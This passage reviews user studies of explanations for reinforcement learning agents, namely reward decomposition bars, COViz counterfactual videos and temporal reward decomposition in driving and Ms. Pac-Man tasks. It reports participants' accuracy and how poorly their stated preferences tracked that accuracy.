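The study is therefore evidence that people can use HRA bars to rank an agent's rewards, but it doesn't show that people can use the bars to predict the agent's behaviour. Repeating the study with drQ would show whether accurate forecasts help more. The driving results are also more reliable than those for Ms. Pac-Man, because the correct answers in the driving simulation came from rewards the researchers had set. For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers judged each agent's preferences from its actions and Q-values, so the values used to draw the bars also helped determine the correct answers.

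The driving agents lose 3 points for a crash, but the explanation chart has bars only for speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane. If a car brakes to avoid a collision, the chart doesn't show that reason.

### Bars with videos of the alternative

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined reward bars with COViz, a method that makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy for a few more steps, and shows a video of the result next to what actually happened. They again used the driving simulation and HRA, and asked people which of two rewards each agent gave more weight.

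In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three types. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| What people saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes without an explanation | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining videos and bars was significantly better than either alone in both studies, while the difference between videos and bars was not significant. Practice could have helped in the second study, which always showed the combination last, but it can't explain the first study's result. The videos may have been useful because they show what the agent's policy does, which HRA's bars do not. People may also have done better with the combination because they had more bars to look at, since the paper describes its chart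 as covering both actions and the bars-only chart as covering the chosen action.

Amitai and colleagues describe the bars alone as better than random guessing. A score of 0.45 is better than chance with three possible answers but worse than chance with two, and their sample question offers only two rewards. The comparison between groups is therefore more informative than the scores.

None of these experiments gave lay users an RDX or an MSX. They all showed raw component values, which are harder to compare, so designers can't learn from these experiments whether subtracting the values or shortening the list would help.

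### What people think of the explanations

People's opinions of an explanation have been a poor guide to how well it works. In the second study by Amitai and colleagues, 57% of participants ranked the videos first, although people gave the fewest correct answers with them. The combination produced the best answers, but 53% ranked it last, and one participant called it too confusing. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between explanation types in either study.

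Anderson and colleagues asked participants how mentally demanding the task was. Among those who saw an explanation, people with reward bars reported significantly higher demand than people with only saliency maps (p = .007). The bars gave them a more detailed understanding of the agent, but designers should take the extra mental effort into account.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. One explanation, temporal reward decomposition, showed forecast rewards for the next 40 steps but no named components, so the study doesn't test reward bars directly. People identified the right goal 34.9% of the time with this explanation, compared with 25% for guessing and 53.0% for a video of the agent in a similar situation.

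Most of the advantage over guessing came from one goal, losing a life as quickly as possible, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the sign alone. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. People's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and they were often much too confident in their answers.
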